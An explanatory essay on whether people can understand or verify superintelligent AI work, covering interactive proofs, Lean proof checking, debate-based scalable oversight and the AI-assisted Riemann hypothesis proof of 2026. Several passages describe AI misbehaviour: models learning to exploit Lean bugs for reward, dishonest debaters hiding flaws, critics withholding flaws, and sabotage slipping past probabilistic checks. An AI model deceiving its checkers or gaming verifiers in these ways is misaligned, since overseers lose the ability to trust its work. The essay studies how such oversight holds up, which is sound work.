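The idea of breaking things down into small steps is useful, but the formula sets the human limit far too high. For a brain using 20 watts at body temperature, B is about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, or the text of several hundred trillion long novels every second. People get lost long before that, so heat can't be the reason. Power use is also a poor measure of understanding, since a kettle uses about a hundred times as much power as a brain.

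Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of how hard something is to follow, because it ignores how long the program runs. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. The program that does this is fairly short, so the results have low complexity, yet some of the wins take more than 500 moves and grandmasters struggle to find any plan in them. A short program could also list every possible proof in order of length until it reached one for a given theorem, so that proof would have low complexity however long it is.

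Li's main evidence is Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a mistake and later recognised it as decisive. But if they eventually saw what the move achieved, it is a better example of an idea people were slow to understand than of one they could never understand.

### Catching crumbs from the table

Ted Chiang's very short story *Catching crumbs from the table* (2000), published in Nature, is written as a journal editorial from a future in which humans are no longer the most intelligent beings. No human has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years. Genetically altered "metahumans" make the discoveries and share them directly from brain to brain. Human journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant human readers.

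The remaining human scientists interpret what metahumans have done. Some decipher their publications, and others take their devices apart to learn how they work. A third group studies a giant particle collider under the Gobi Desert from a distance, using a neutrino detector that metahumans also built and people don't understand either. The editorial defends all this work, partly because humans might notice uses that metahumans would overlook, such as a treatment that gradually raises an adult's mind to the metahuman level. 4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a blog post about the story, calls this kind of science "oddly familiar".

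The human scientists do make progress. Experiments recently confirmed one reading of some ten-year-old metahuman genetics papers, which suggests that time and translation explain at least some of the gap. But a steady ten-year delay could still leave people understanding very little. If metahuman knowledge doubled every two years, people ten years behind would understand at most about 3% (1/2⁵) of it.

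The metahumans in Chiang's story make little effort to be understood. People could ask an AI to explain its work as often as they liked, and could train it to explain things better. They might therefore understand more than the story's human scientists do, unless they lacked a concept that the explanation required.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose an AI produced a theory that passed every test but that nobody could follow. Researchers could teach it to volunteers and regularly give them problems that required its central idea, using new problems each time so that volunteers could not memorise the answers. If the obstacle was the theory's length, scores should rise with more hours, better tools and larger teams. If it was a concept the volunteers could not form, scores should stay at the level of guessing, like a rat's in the prime-number maze.

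Flat scores could also mean that the teaching was bad. They would be better evidence of a limit on human understanding if many teachers with different methods all failed at the same point, while AI systems of several designs learned the idea easily. If volunteers began to extend the theory without help, that would show that humans can understand that theory.

Claims that a particular question is beyond people are easier to refute than to prove. The philosopher John Locke thought people would never have a true science of matter, and McGinn accepts that Locke now looks wrong. Deutsch's general claim is harder to test, and he told Patel that no experiment could prove it wrong. He would want an explanation of why a certain idea was impossible for people, like the proofs that some mathematical statements are undecidable. A superintelligence that understood human brains well enough might be able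 to give one, as people can explain why some ideas are impossible for rats, but people would still have to decide whether to believe it.

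## Checking work that the checker could not have produced

People may be able to rely on a superintelligence's work without understanding it, if they can verify that it is right. Checking is easy for a sudoku solution and possible even for a proof too long for anyone to read. It is much harder for a business plan or a new law, and harder still if whoever produced the work is trying to fool the checker.

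### Why checking can be easier than finding

Multiplying 89 by 97 takes a minute on paper. Finding two smaller numbers whose product is 8,633 takes much longer, because you have to try one divisor after another. The difference grows quickly as the numbers get larger. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses the product of two 1,000-digit primes as an example. A computer can check the two factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, makes the same point about sudoku. A puzzle with 50 empty squares has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible fillings, but a finished grid is quick to check.

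Computer scientists put a problem in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. They put it in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question asks whether the reverse is true. If it were, a computer could quickly solve any problem whose solutions it could quickly check. Most experts think it isn't, but nobody had proved it either way by December 2026. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow predicted in the comments on the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that any proof would have to be surprising, because the usual tools won't work.

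### Testing a stronger prover with random questions

Some claims have no short solution to inspect. If someone tells you that 2¹⁰⁰ numbers add up to a certain total, you can't add them yourself, but you can still test the claim by asking questions that the other side can't predict. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker checker by answering such questions, and the checker doesn't have to trust the prover.

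The sum-check protocol, which Fortnow and three colleagues devised around 1990, is the classic example. Take the formula

g(x, y) = xy + 2x,

and do all the arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The prover claims that if x and y can each be 0 or 1, the four values of g add up to 5. They are 0, 0, 2 and 3, so the claim is true, but suppose that the checker can't do the addition.

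The checker first asks for the sum over y alone, with x left as an unknown X. This is 2X + 3X, so an honest prover sends 5X. The checker puts in 0 and 1, confirms that 0 + 5 = 5, and then picks a random number, say 7. At X = 7, 5X is 35, so the prover now has to show that g(7, 0) and g(7, 1) add up to 35. The prover sends 7Y + 14, which is g with x fixed at 7. The checker confirms that 14 + 21 = 35 and picks another random number, say 10. At Y = 10, 7Y + 14 is 84. The checker then works out g(7, 10) directly, gets 70 + 14 = 84, and accepts the claim.

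A prover who claims that the total is 6 can get through the early checks but runs into trouble at the end:

| | Honest prover | Cheating prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 5 | 6 |
| First formula | 5X | 6X |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Its value at 7 | 35 | 42 |
| Second formula | 7Y + 14 | 14Y + 14 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 14 + 21 = 35 | 14 + 28 = 42 |
| Its value at 10 | 84 | 154, which leaves 53 |
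| The checker's own value of g(7, 10) | 84 | 84 |

To support a false total, the prover has to send a formula other than 5X. Both formulas describe straight lines, and two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible picks. The checker therefore has at most a 1 in 101 chance of picking a number where the false formula gives the correct value. The second round gives the prover one more such chance, so a false claim passes with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. If the checker runs the whole test three times with new random numbers, that probability falls below 1 in 100,000.

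The checker must keep each number secret until the prover has answered. A prover who knew the next number would be 7 could send 36X + 86. Modulo 101, its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, which matches the false claim, but its value at 7 is 35, the correct value. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the test and pass.

For a formula with n variables, none raised to a power higher than d, and arithmetic modulo a prime p, the chance of missing a lie is at most nd/p. With 100 variables, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the checker needs only 100 rounds and a single value of g. A prime as small as 101 would be useless, but one close to 10¹⁸ would cut the chance of error to about one in 10¹⁶. By the end, the checker has verified the total without understanding why it is right.

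### What the theorem IP = PSPACE promises

In 1992 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a prover can convince a checker who has limited time and can make random choices. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more. One problem in PSPACE is working out who wins a board game with perfect play, on a board of any size, if the game must end within a reasonable number of moves. Nobody knows a short proof of such a win that a checker could simply read, because the winner needs an answer to every possible reply.

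According to the theorem, a person with an ordinary computer could in principle test a superintelligence's answer to any of these problems. A true answer would always pass if the superintelligence followed the protocol, and a false one would almost always fail, however clever the superintelligence was. But proving a true answer might take the superintelligence an astronomical amount of computing. Later protocols reduce the computing it would need for many problems, and related methods are already widely used.

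The question also has to be in exact mathematical form. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain that this is an obstacle for AI because some questions, such as whether a legal contract is good, depend on human judgement, which a protocol can consult but can't express as a formula. Other researchers have proved that no interactive proof works for every computation that relies on such judgements. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the checker has to check them all.

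Chen and colleagues found a way round this for results that stay the same when a small share of the judgements are wrong. Suppose it would take errors in more than 1% of the judgements to change the verdict on a contract. If errors had changed it, a checker who re-examined 500 judgements at random would have less than a 1% chance of missing every error, whether the AI had relied on ten thousand judgements or ten billion. They suggest making results robust to a few errors by, for example, asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This would help with careless mistakes, but not with ones that most people make.

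### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A user writes a formal statement of the theorem, along with any definitions it needs. The user or an AI then writes a proof, mostly in short commands. A large part of Lean, the elaborator, expands these commands into a complete proof. A much smaller part, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

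The elaborator is complicated and has bugs, but ideally the bugs do no harm because the kernel checks whatever the elaborator produces. It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof, how long it is or whether anybody can follow it. A person only has to trust the kernel, the axioms (the assumptions the proof starts from) and the formal statement.

The kernel has failed occasionally. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) started a discussion among Lean users about how far to trust such proofs, in which Niels Voss listed past problems. In May 2025 a developer found a kernel bug that could have let a false proof through, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. In another case, some proofs from the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI turned out to be invalid. A bug in an old version of Lean had silently filled gaps in them with a placeholder that users put in unfinished proofs.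 Asking Lean to list the proofs' axioms would have exposed the placeholders.

Such bugs are more of a concern with AI than with human mathematicians. Developers often reward a model during training when Lean accepts its proof, so a model that stumbles on a bug learns to use it. A user can reduce the risk by running the proof through a second, independent checker. Rute also wants a trusted person to write the statement in advance, so software can confirm that the AI proved that statement and not an easier one. Eleven months before Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another participant, Elliot Glazer, imagined a website where anyone could paste in a proof of it and find out whether the proof counted.

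### Whether the statement means what people intended

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose you want to prove the famous conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but you mistakenly define "prime" as "odd". An AI could prove the statement in one line, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, even though it shows nothing about primes. A commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* considered a misstated theorem a more likely problem than a bug in Lean.

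Real mistakes are harder to spot. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about a quantity that changes in random steps, each zero on average given everything that has happened so far. An early formal version also required each step to be known before it happened. A step that is known in advance and zero on average must be exactly zero, so the theorem applied only to quantities that never changed.

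Qiu and colleagues compared 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects with the mathematics each was meant to express, and judged that 110 didn't match. They had searched the projects' histories for likely mismatches, so this isn't a typical error rate. They used an AI model for the first round of judgements and gave the uncertain cases to a person. The best of the six models they then tested agreed with the final judgements 82.7% of the time.

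One of the mismatches was that a formal version of the sum-check protocol allowed number systems in which 1 + 1 = 1 and subtraction is impossible, while the original did not. The same model correctly rejected the formal version, but it dismissed the actual mismatch with a false argument and objected to something else. Someone who saw only its verdict would have trusted its reasoning too much.

Reviewing a theorem's statement can still take far less work than reviewing its proof. In one project on random motion, the main theorem depended on 227 formal items, but reviewers needed to read only 14 of them to see what it meant. Many people will also scrutinise the statement of a famous problem, though a minor lemma may get no attention. But reviewers have to understand the statement. If a superintelligence proved a theorem about a concept that no human could form, Lean could confirm that the proof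 was valid, but no human would know what the theorem meant.

Lean also can't show whether a theorem is worth proving. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

### Goals without a formula and effects that come later

Most of what people want from an AI has no formal definition. A comment on the essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* discusses choosing the fridge that best serves the buyer's long-term values. Nobody knows how to write that condition down. If an AI gave a mathematical proof that a particular fridge was best, the buyer could check every step and still be unable to tell whether the proof's assumptions about their values were right.

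A product can also pass every test that people think of and still have faults that appear later. John Wentworth, the AI safety researcher who wrote the essay, has often had a sore neck after sitting at a badly arranged desk. The pain came long after he sat down, and he had to think before he traced it to the angle of the screen. Another comment mentions zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil, whose problems emerged only after companies had built and sold them, in some cases decades later. People can eventually discover such faults by waiting, but that doesn't help someone who has to approve a plan this year.

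### Debate, and flaws that nobody can find

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let weaker judges reliably evaluate the work of stronger systems. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such method, debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate between two AIs with a large change to a computer program. One AI writes the code, and the other claims that one of its functions gives a wrong result. The first AI traces through the function, and the second objects to a step that relies on outside code. They narrow the dispute until the only question left is which version of the outside code is in use, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest. If each claim rests on ten smaller ones and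 the argument is six levels deep, it has a million basic claims, but the judge has to check only one.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited time could get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE if the debaters were perfect. Unlike Shamir's theorem, theirs still holds when the answer depends on human judgement. Chen and colleagues object that it requires two equally able AIs, at least one of them honest, and relies on lies being easier to refute than to tell.

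A debater can make a lie very hard to refute. Suppose a dishonest AI claims that a huge number is prime, when it is really the product of two secret primes. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. To win, the opponent would have to say which range contains one, which is as hard as breaking the codes that protect the internet. Both AIs know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debates between people.

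In this example the judge could run the quick test. In other cases the honest side may have no quick test and can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

One remedy is to make the AI write out its whole argument in steps that a person can judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras showed that the judge would then need to read only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract or computation was. But writing everything out can take an enormous amount of work, which the original form of debate was supposed to avoid.

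Prover-estimator debate changes the opponent's task. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, as before. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the claim she picked until they reach one a human can judge directly. Alice earns points by being right about Bob's errors.

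If one of Alice's ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can say that each is 90% likely to be true and that her argument as a whole is certainly wrong. If Alice picks a claim at random, it will be true nine times out of ten, as Bob estimated, so on average she gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't reliably improve on, and that finding them takes only a limited amount of computing beyond what she uses.

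This protection has a price. Suppose that all ten of Alice's claims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob could give exactly the same estimates and again call her argument wrong. He would be badly wrong about the conclusion but only ten percentage points out on each claim, so Alice would earn little by correcting him. An honest prover can therefore be sure of winning only with arguments that don't depend on such small differences. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

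the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε.

An argument that needs all of its ten claims has a ρ of 10. If two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. So an argument from many separate pieces of evidence can do well in this kind of debate, while a long chain of reasoning does badly. Mathematical proofs are such chains, but an AI could write those parts of its argument in Lean.

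The method errs on the side of rejecting true claims, which is the safer mistake if people can do without them. But the guarantee holds only on average, and it assumes that the human judgements at the end are sound. The bound on Bob's work also grows eightfold with each extra claim he has to assess at once. For ten claims that is a factor of about a billion, so Alice would have to split her argument into only a few claims at each step.

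The paper itself shows how hard it can be to find a flaw. The main theorem in an early version was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three other researchers found and fixed the mistake, and they are now among the paper's authors.

### Is checking easier in general?

Christiano thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Testing whether a computer chip works is far easier than building it, and verifying general relativity was easier than inventing it. If AI safety research is similar, people could delegate much of it to AI and check the results.

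Wentworth expects the opposite from most delegation. He writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that if he picked almost any object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would find it was worse than it could be in some way that mattered to him. Buyers don't notice such faults, so companies have little reason to fix them. He and Christiano once argued at length about portable air conditioners with a single hose. These blow hot air out of the window, which draws in warm air from outside. The owner feels a cold breeze and may never find out how much of the cooling is wasted.

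Several readers thought this essay confused two claims, that checking is easier than producing and that checking is easy. Someone who can't spot every fault in a fridge is still better off buying one than building one. That argument works well for ordinary shopping, where a hidden fault usually does little harm. Wentworth replied that delegating to a powerful AI would fail if people's survival depended on even one property they couldn't check.

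He also rejects P versus NP as evidence for Christiano's view. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Other problems can be easier to solve than to check. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

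One reply was that nobody has to accept a program they can't check. If you ask for a program that stops and can't tell whether the one you receive does, you can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. You can also ask for evidence along with the work. It is hard to tell whether a huge number is the product of two primes, but whoever made it by multiplying them can hand over the primes. Many websites similarly make users write comments in a restricted format, because it is hard to check that arbitrary web code is harmless. This is sensible advice for delegating work to AI, though it means giving up any work that can't be put in a form people can check.

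Wentworth thinks the main difficulty is an opponent who hides flaws on purpose. Someone checking a program for security has to consider every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. He argues that reviewing a scientific paper seems easy because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If they faced a death sentence for missing an error, almost nobody would feel competent to review. His critic answered that nobody would dare to write a paper under that rule either.

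The critic's better answer was that people can get help finding flaws. Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, makes the same argument in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but if an AI points to a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real. Wentworth's critic had looked at entries to a contest for programs with deliberately hidden flaws, and found that even laypeople could recognise most of the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth thought the lack of harder examples proved little, because people wouldn't notice the best-hidden flaws. He cited juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't tell which lawyer's reasoning is sound, though juries also go wrong for other reasons, such as ignoring their instructions.

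Separating two kinds of claim resolves part of the disagreement. A claim that there is a flaw on line 212 is usually easy to check, and AI critics can make many such claims. A claim that there are no flaws is much harder to check, because a critic that stops reporting flaws may have missed some or may be withholding them. Lean can determine whether a mathematical proof is free of flaws, but no known method can do this for a plan that would affect the whole economy.

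Yudkowsky thinks the second kind is the one that matters. People normally find out whether something works by trying it, and he accepts in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that they might solve every problem on his list with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he expects them to get only one try with the first AI that could kill everyone. He also argues that any plan simple enough for people to check would be too weak to save them. That claim is too broad as a general rule about checking, because the sum-check protocol and Lean let weak checkers verify results far beyond their own abilities. It is more plausible for plans whose success depends on how billions of people will react.

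Wentworth's critic thought that a reasonable chance of catching misconduct would be enough for people to delegate work to AI. Investigators miss plenty of fraud, but the risk of being caught still discourages it. If checkers had a 30% chance of catching each attempt at sabotage, an AI that needed ten successful attempts would get away with all of them less than 3% of the time, but one that needed only a single attempt would succeed 70% of the time.

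## How mathematicians dealt with proofs they could not follow

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to help prove the four-colour theorem: four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a border look the same, provided that each country is in one piece. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of neighbouring countries and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. A computer then spent more than 1,000 hours confirming that four colours are enough for any map with one of these arrangements if they are enough for a smaller map made by shrinking it. If some maps needed five colours, the smallest of them would contain one of the arrangements, so it would shrink to a map that needs only four. It would then need only four itself, which is a contradiction, so no map needs five.

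The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this computer-assisted proof was a new kind of evidence. Mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could read all of it and see that it was right. Nobody could do that with the computer's part, so anyone who accepted the theorem was relying on a machine, much as a chemist relies on a thermometer.

In 2005, Georges Gonthier checked the whole proof with Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, so mathematicians no longer had to trust Appel and Haken's own program. Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, mentions this alongside the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales had announced a proof in 1998, but after several years the referees could say only that they were 99% certain of it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* also states that some papers in the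 best journals are wrong, and that mathematicians now trust a proof that Lean accepts at least as much as they trust the strictest peer review.

In all these cases, the mathematicians understood their own proofs. Appel and Haken knew why their strategy worked, but there were thousands of routine cases, too many for them to check themselves. In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked for a computer check of his proof because nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it, as Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* recounts. The check took half a year and confirmed that he was right. But when a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, even the person who published it couldn't explain parts of it.

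### Seventeen million lines and a four-page note

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which Bernhard Riemann extended to complex numbers in 1859. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that at every other zero the real part of s is exactly ½. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Write P(x) for the number of primes up to x, and li(x) for a standard smooth estimate of it. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

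|P(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π).

For x = 10¹², the estimate can therefore be wrong by at most about 1.1 million. The actual error is 38,263, out of more than 37 billion primes. Few mathematicians doubted the hypothesis, but nobody could rule out an exception.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17,374,215 lines of Lean, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese summary of the release. The Lean library also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions. It came with a four-page note but no written proof.

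Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces much of the note. Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Suppose you want to show that an equation has few solutions. Stepanov's method is to build a polynomial of degree D that is zero at each of the N solutions, and to make each zero count m times, as x = 3 counts twice in (x − 3)². A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros when you count them this way, so

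mN ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m.

The bound is good only if m is large. Mathematicians confirm that a polynomial's zero is repeated by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge steered the work towards a substitute, a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which imitates one repetition. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested using about √X lifts, or about a million if X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this idea to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

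Levent Alpöge said Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. His description of them came from a machine-written summary, and he warned that it "might make zero sense". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics."

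The note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, too unreadable to post, and many newspapers repeated the figure. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that three days later Alpöge said it had been a joke.

### Checked in a day

Mathematicians did not have to take Alpöge's or Anthropic's word for the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop Lean and its mathematical library, declared "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis in advance, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. They ran the checks on a plain export of the proof, so that any malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

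Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this helps because a bug in one checker is unlikely to turn up in another. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran one of these in three minutes and 15 seconds, and another checker in just under 28 minutes.

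Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own tests and published the results on a page that also links to other people's. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems rest on 1,484,729 definitions and results and assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

Tymoczko's point still holds, since everyone who accepts the proof is trusting computers. But the remaining doubt is very small, because the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs had unnoticed bugs that let through the same error. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told The New York Times that he was 98% or 99% certain the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times. Hales's referees took years to become about as certain of his proof.

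### From 24 years of reading to five weeks

Someone reading Alpöge's library at ten seconds a line for 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to finish. Only one of its 175,187 files contained any comments to help a reader, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a Chinese report on attempts to shorten the code. Alpöge himself said the code was full of garbage.

Volunteers immediately tried to shrink the library. They found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of it. The rest built the tools for that argument, including large areas of established mathematics that nobody had yet put into Lean. The volunteers used software to delete everything the main theorems didn't use, but this removed only about 8% of the library, and the trimmed version wouldn't compile.

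On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, and several colleagues posted two complete rewrites. One has about 300,000 lines of code and extensive notes for readers, and the other has about 76,000 lines and is meant only to be short. Claude wrote all the code and notes in both, while the people gave directions and advice. Sernau said they had expanded all the nested definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for steps they could merge or drop, and then grouped the steps into definitions again. Splitting the original into so many files had hidden much of the repetition. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Rubinstein tested the compact version the next day, and six checkers accepted it.

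Reading 76,000 lines at ten seconds each takes a little over five working weeks. This count leaves out comments and blank lines, while the figure of 17.4 million includes them, so the reduction is slightly smaller than it looks. With those lines included, the compact version has about 113,000 lines, less than a hundredth of the original, and would take about eight working weeks to read.

Another way to judge the length is the "de Bruijn factor", which is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the same proof written for people. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) took the term from a recent book about Lean. One account of the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical language runs to 1,155 pages, or about 46,000 lines at 40 lines a page. On that basis, the factor was nearly 400 for Alpöge's library and less than 2 for the compact version. A skilled human author would probably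 need far fewer pages, which would raise both figures, but most of the library's length clearly did not come from the difficulty of the ideas.

Even the compact version is easier to verify than to follow. When Sernau's team posted the rewrites, they stressed that only machines had checked them and that no mathematician had read them through.

### Explanations written largely by AI

Siniša Slijepčević, a mathematician at the University of Zagreb, told the Croatian site srednja.hr that at least ten accounts of the basic ideas were circulating within a day of the release. He estimated that they covered only the top 15% to 20% of the proof. The most valuable ideas seemed to lie in the construction of one complicated object, the "theta tower", which he compared to a very deep hole that people had to dig out layer by layer.

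Fuller accounts followed over the next two weeks, and AI did much of the work on most of them.

| Account | What it offers | AI's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages in the style of classical number theory | Written with Claude, Codex and Gemini |
| Rubinstein's outline | The basic argument in 15 steps | Not stated |
| Zagreb article | The whole proof in ordinary mathematical language | Several dozen AI agents working for four days |
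| The rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages | Substantial |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's version | 1,155 pages | Substantial |

The 15-step outline gives the best idea of how the proof works. According to the Czech site Root.cz, the argument constructs objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but can't be very large themselves. A whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ must be zero or at least 2¹⁰⁰ in size, so a limit on its size leaves few possible values. This resembles Stepanov's inequality, with repeated divisibility in place of repeated zeros. Surprisingly, the objects come from elliptic curves and theta functions, which seem to have little to do with counting primes.

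Rubinstein's longer guide leaves much unexplained. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces this inequality to 13 further statements, none of which it fully proves. Rubinstein notes which inputs he took from the Lean proof and lists what he still has to write up. For now, readers can see how the hypothesis follows from the 13 statements, but they have to take those statements on trust.

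Slijepčević's team examined the proof in more detail, using an AI platform it had built for mathematics. Mathematicians sent the platform hundreds of prompts to keep its agents from getting lost in what he called the proof's "dirty" structure. The team found that some key steps used results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whose names did not appear in the code. In early December, he said that people already understood the key elements well and that a professional mathematician could now check the whole proof by hand, though it would probably take several years.

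Lean has checked the code, but nobody has checked most of these explanations. According to Root.cz, the two longest had not had a full independent review by people. An AI could describe a correct proof wrongly, and a reader who is still learning the subject might not notice. The safest explanations link each step to the matching piece of code.

Even so, progress was faster than some experts expected. Maynard's colleague Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that he thought the proof used "completely different ingredients" from earlier work, and the article suggested that identifying them might take months or years. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, thought the community could get a readable version below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000. A readable version of 1,155 pages existed within about a week.

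### Whether he should have released it

Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal, who called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof did not answer it at all.

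Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), on the blog Persiflage. He tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. In his view, Conrad was thinking of a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Calegari borrowed an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt and compared Alpöge to someone who had found the book containing the proof in a library of every possible book. Now everyone could try to read it. Calegari later accepted a reader's objection that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and admitted that he didn't know how to judge the achievement.

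One reader of Calegari's post pointed out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though nobody understands the whole proof. That proof fills thousands of pages by about a hundred authors. The comparison is only partly fair, because each part of it had an author who understood it and could in principle explain it, while nobody could explain some parts of the Riemann proof.

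Calegari seems right that withholding the proof would have been worse, since outsiders could begin work on it only because they had the code. But Granville's complaint also has some merit. Anthropic had a far more readable version five days later, so a short delay would have saved volunteers much effort. When Sernau's version came out, one developer, working alone with an OpenAI model on a $100 subscription, had already rewritten about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines.

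Maynard's reaction was closer to disappointment. "We really wanted to know why it was true," he said. Mathematicians had valued the problem partly because they expected a proof to require new ideas. Understanding AI quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that people were "pretty sure" a proof would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The links between primes and theta functions may turn out to be such a connection. Maynard told Nature that the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it.

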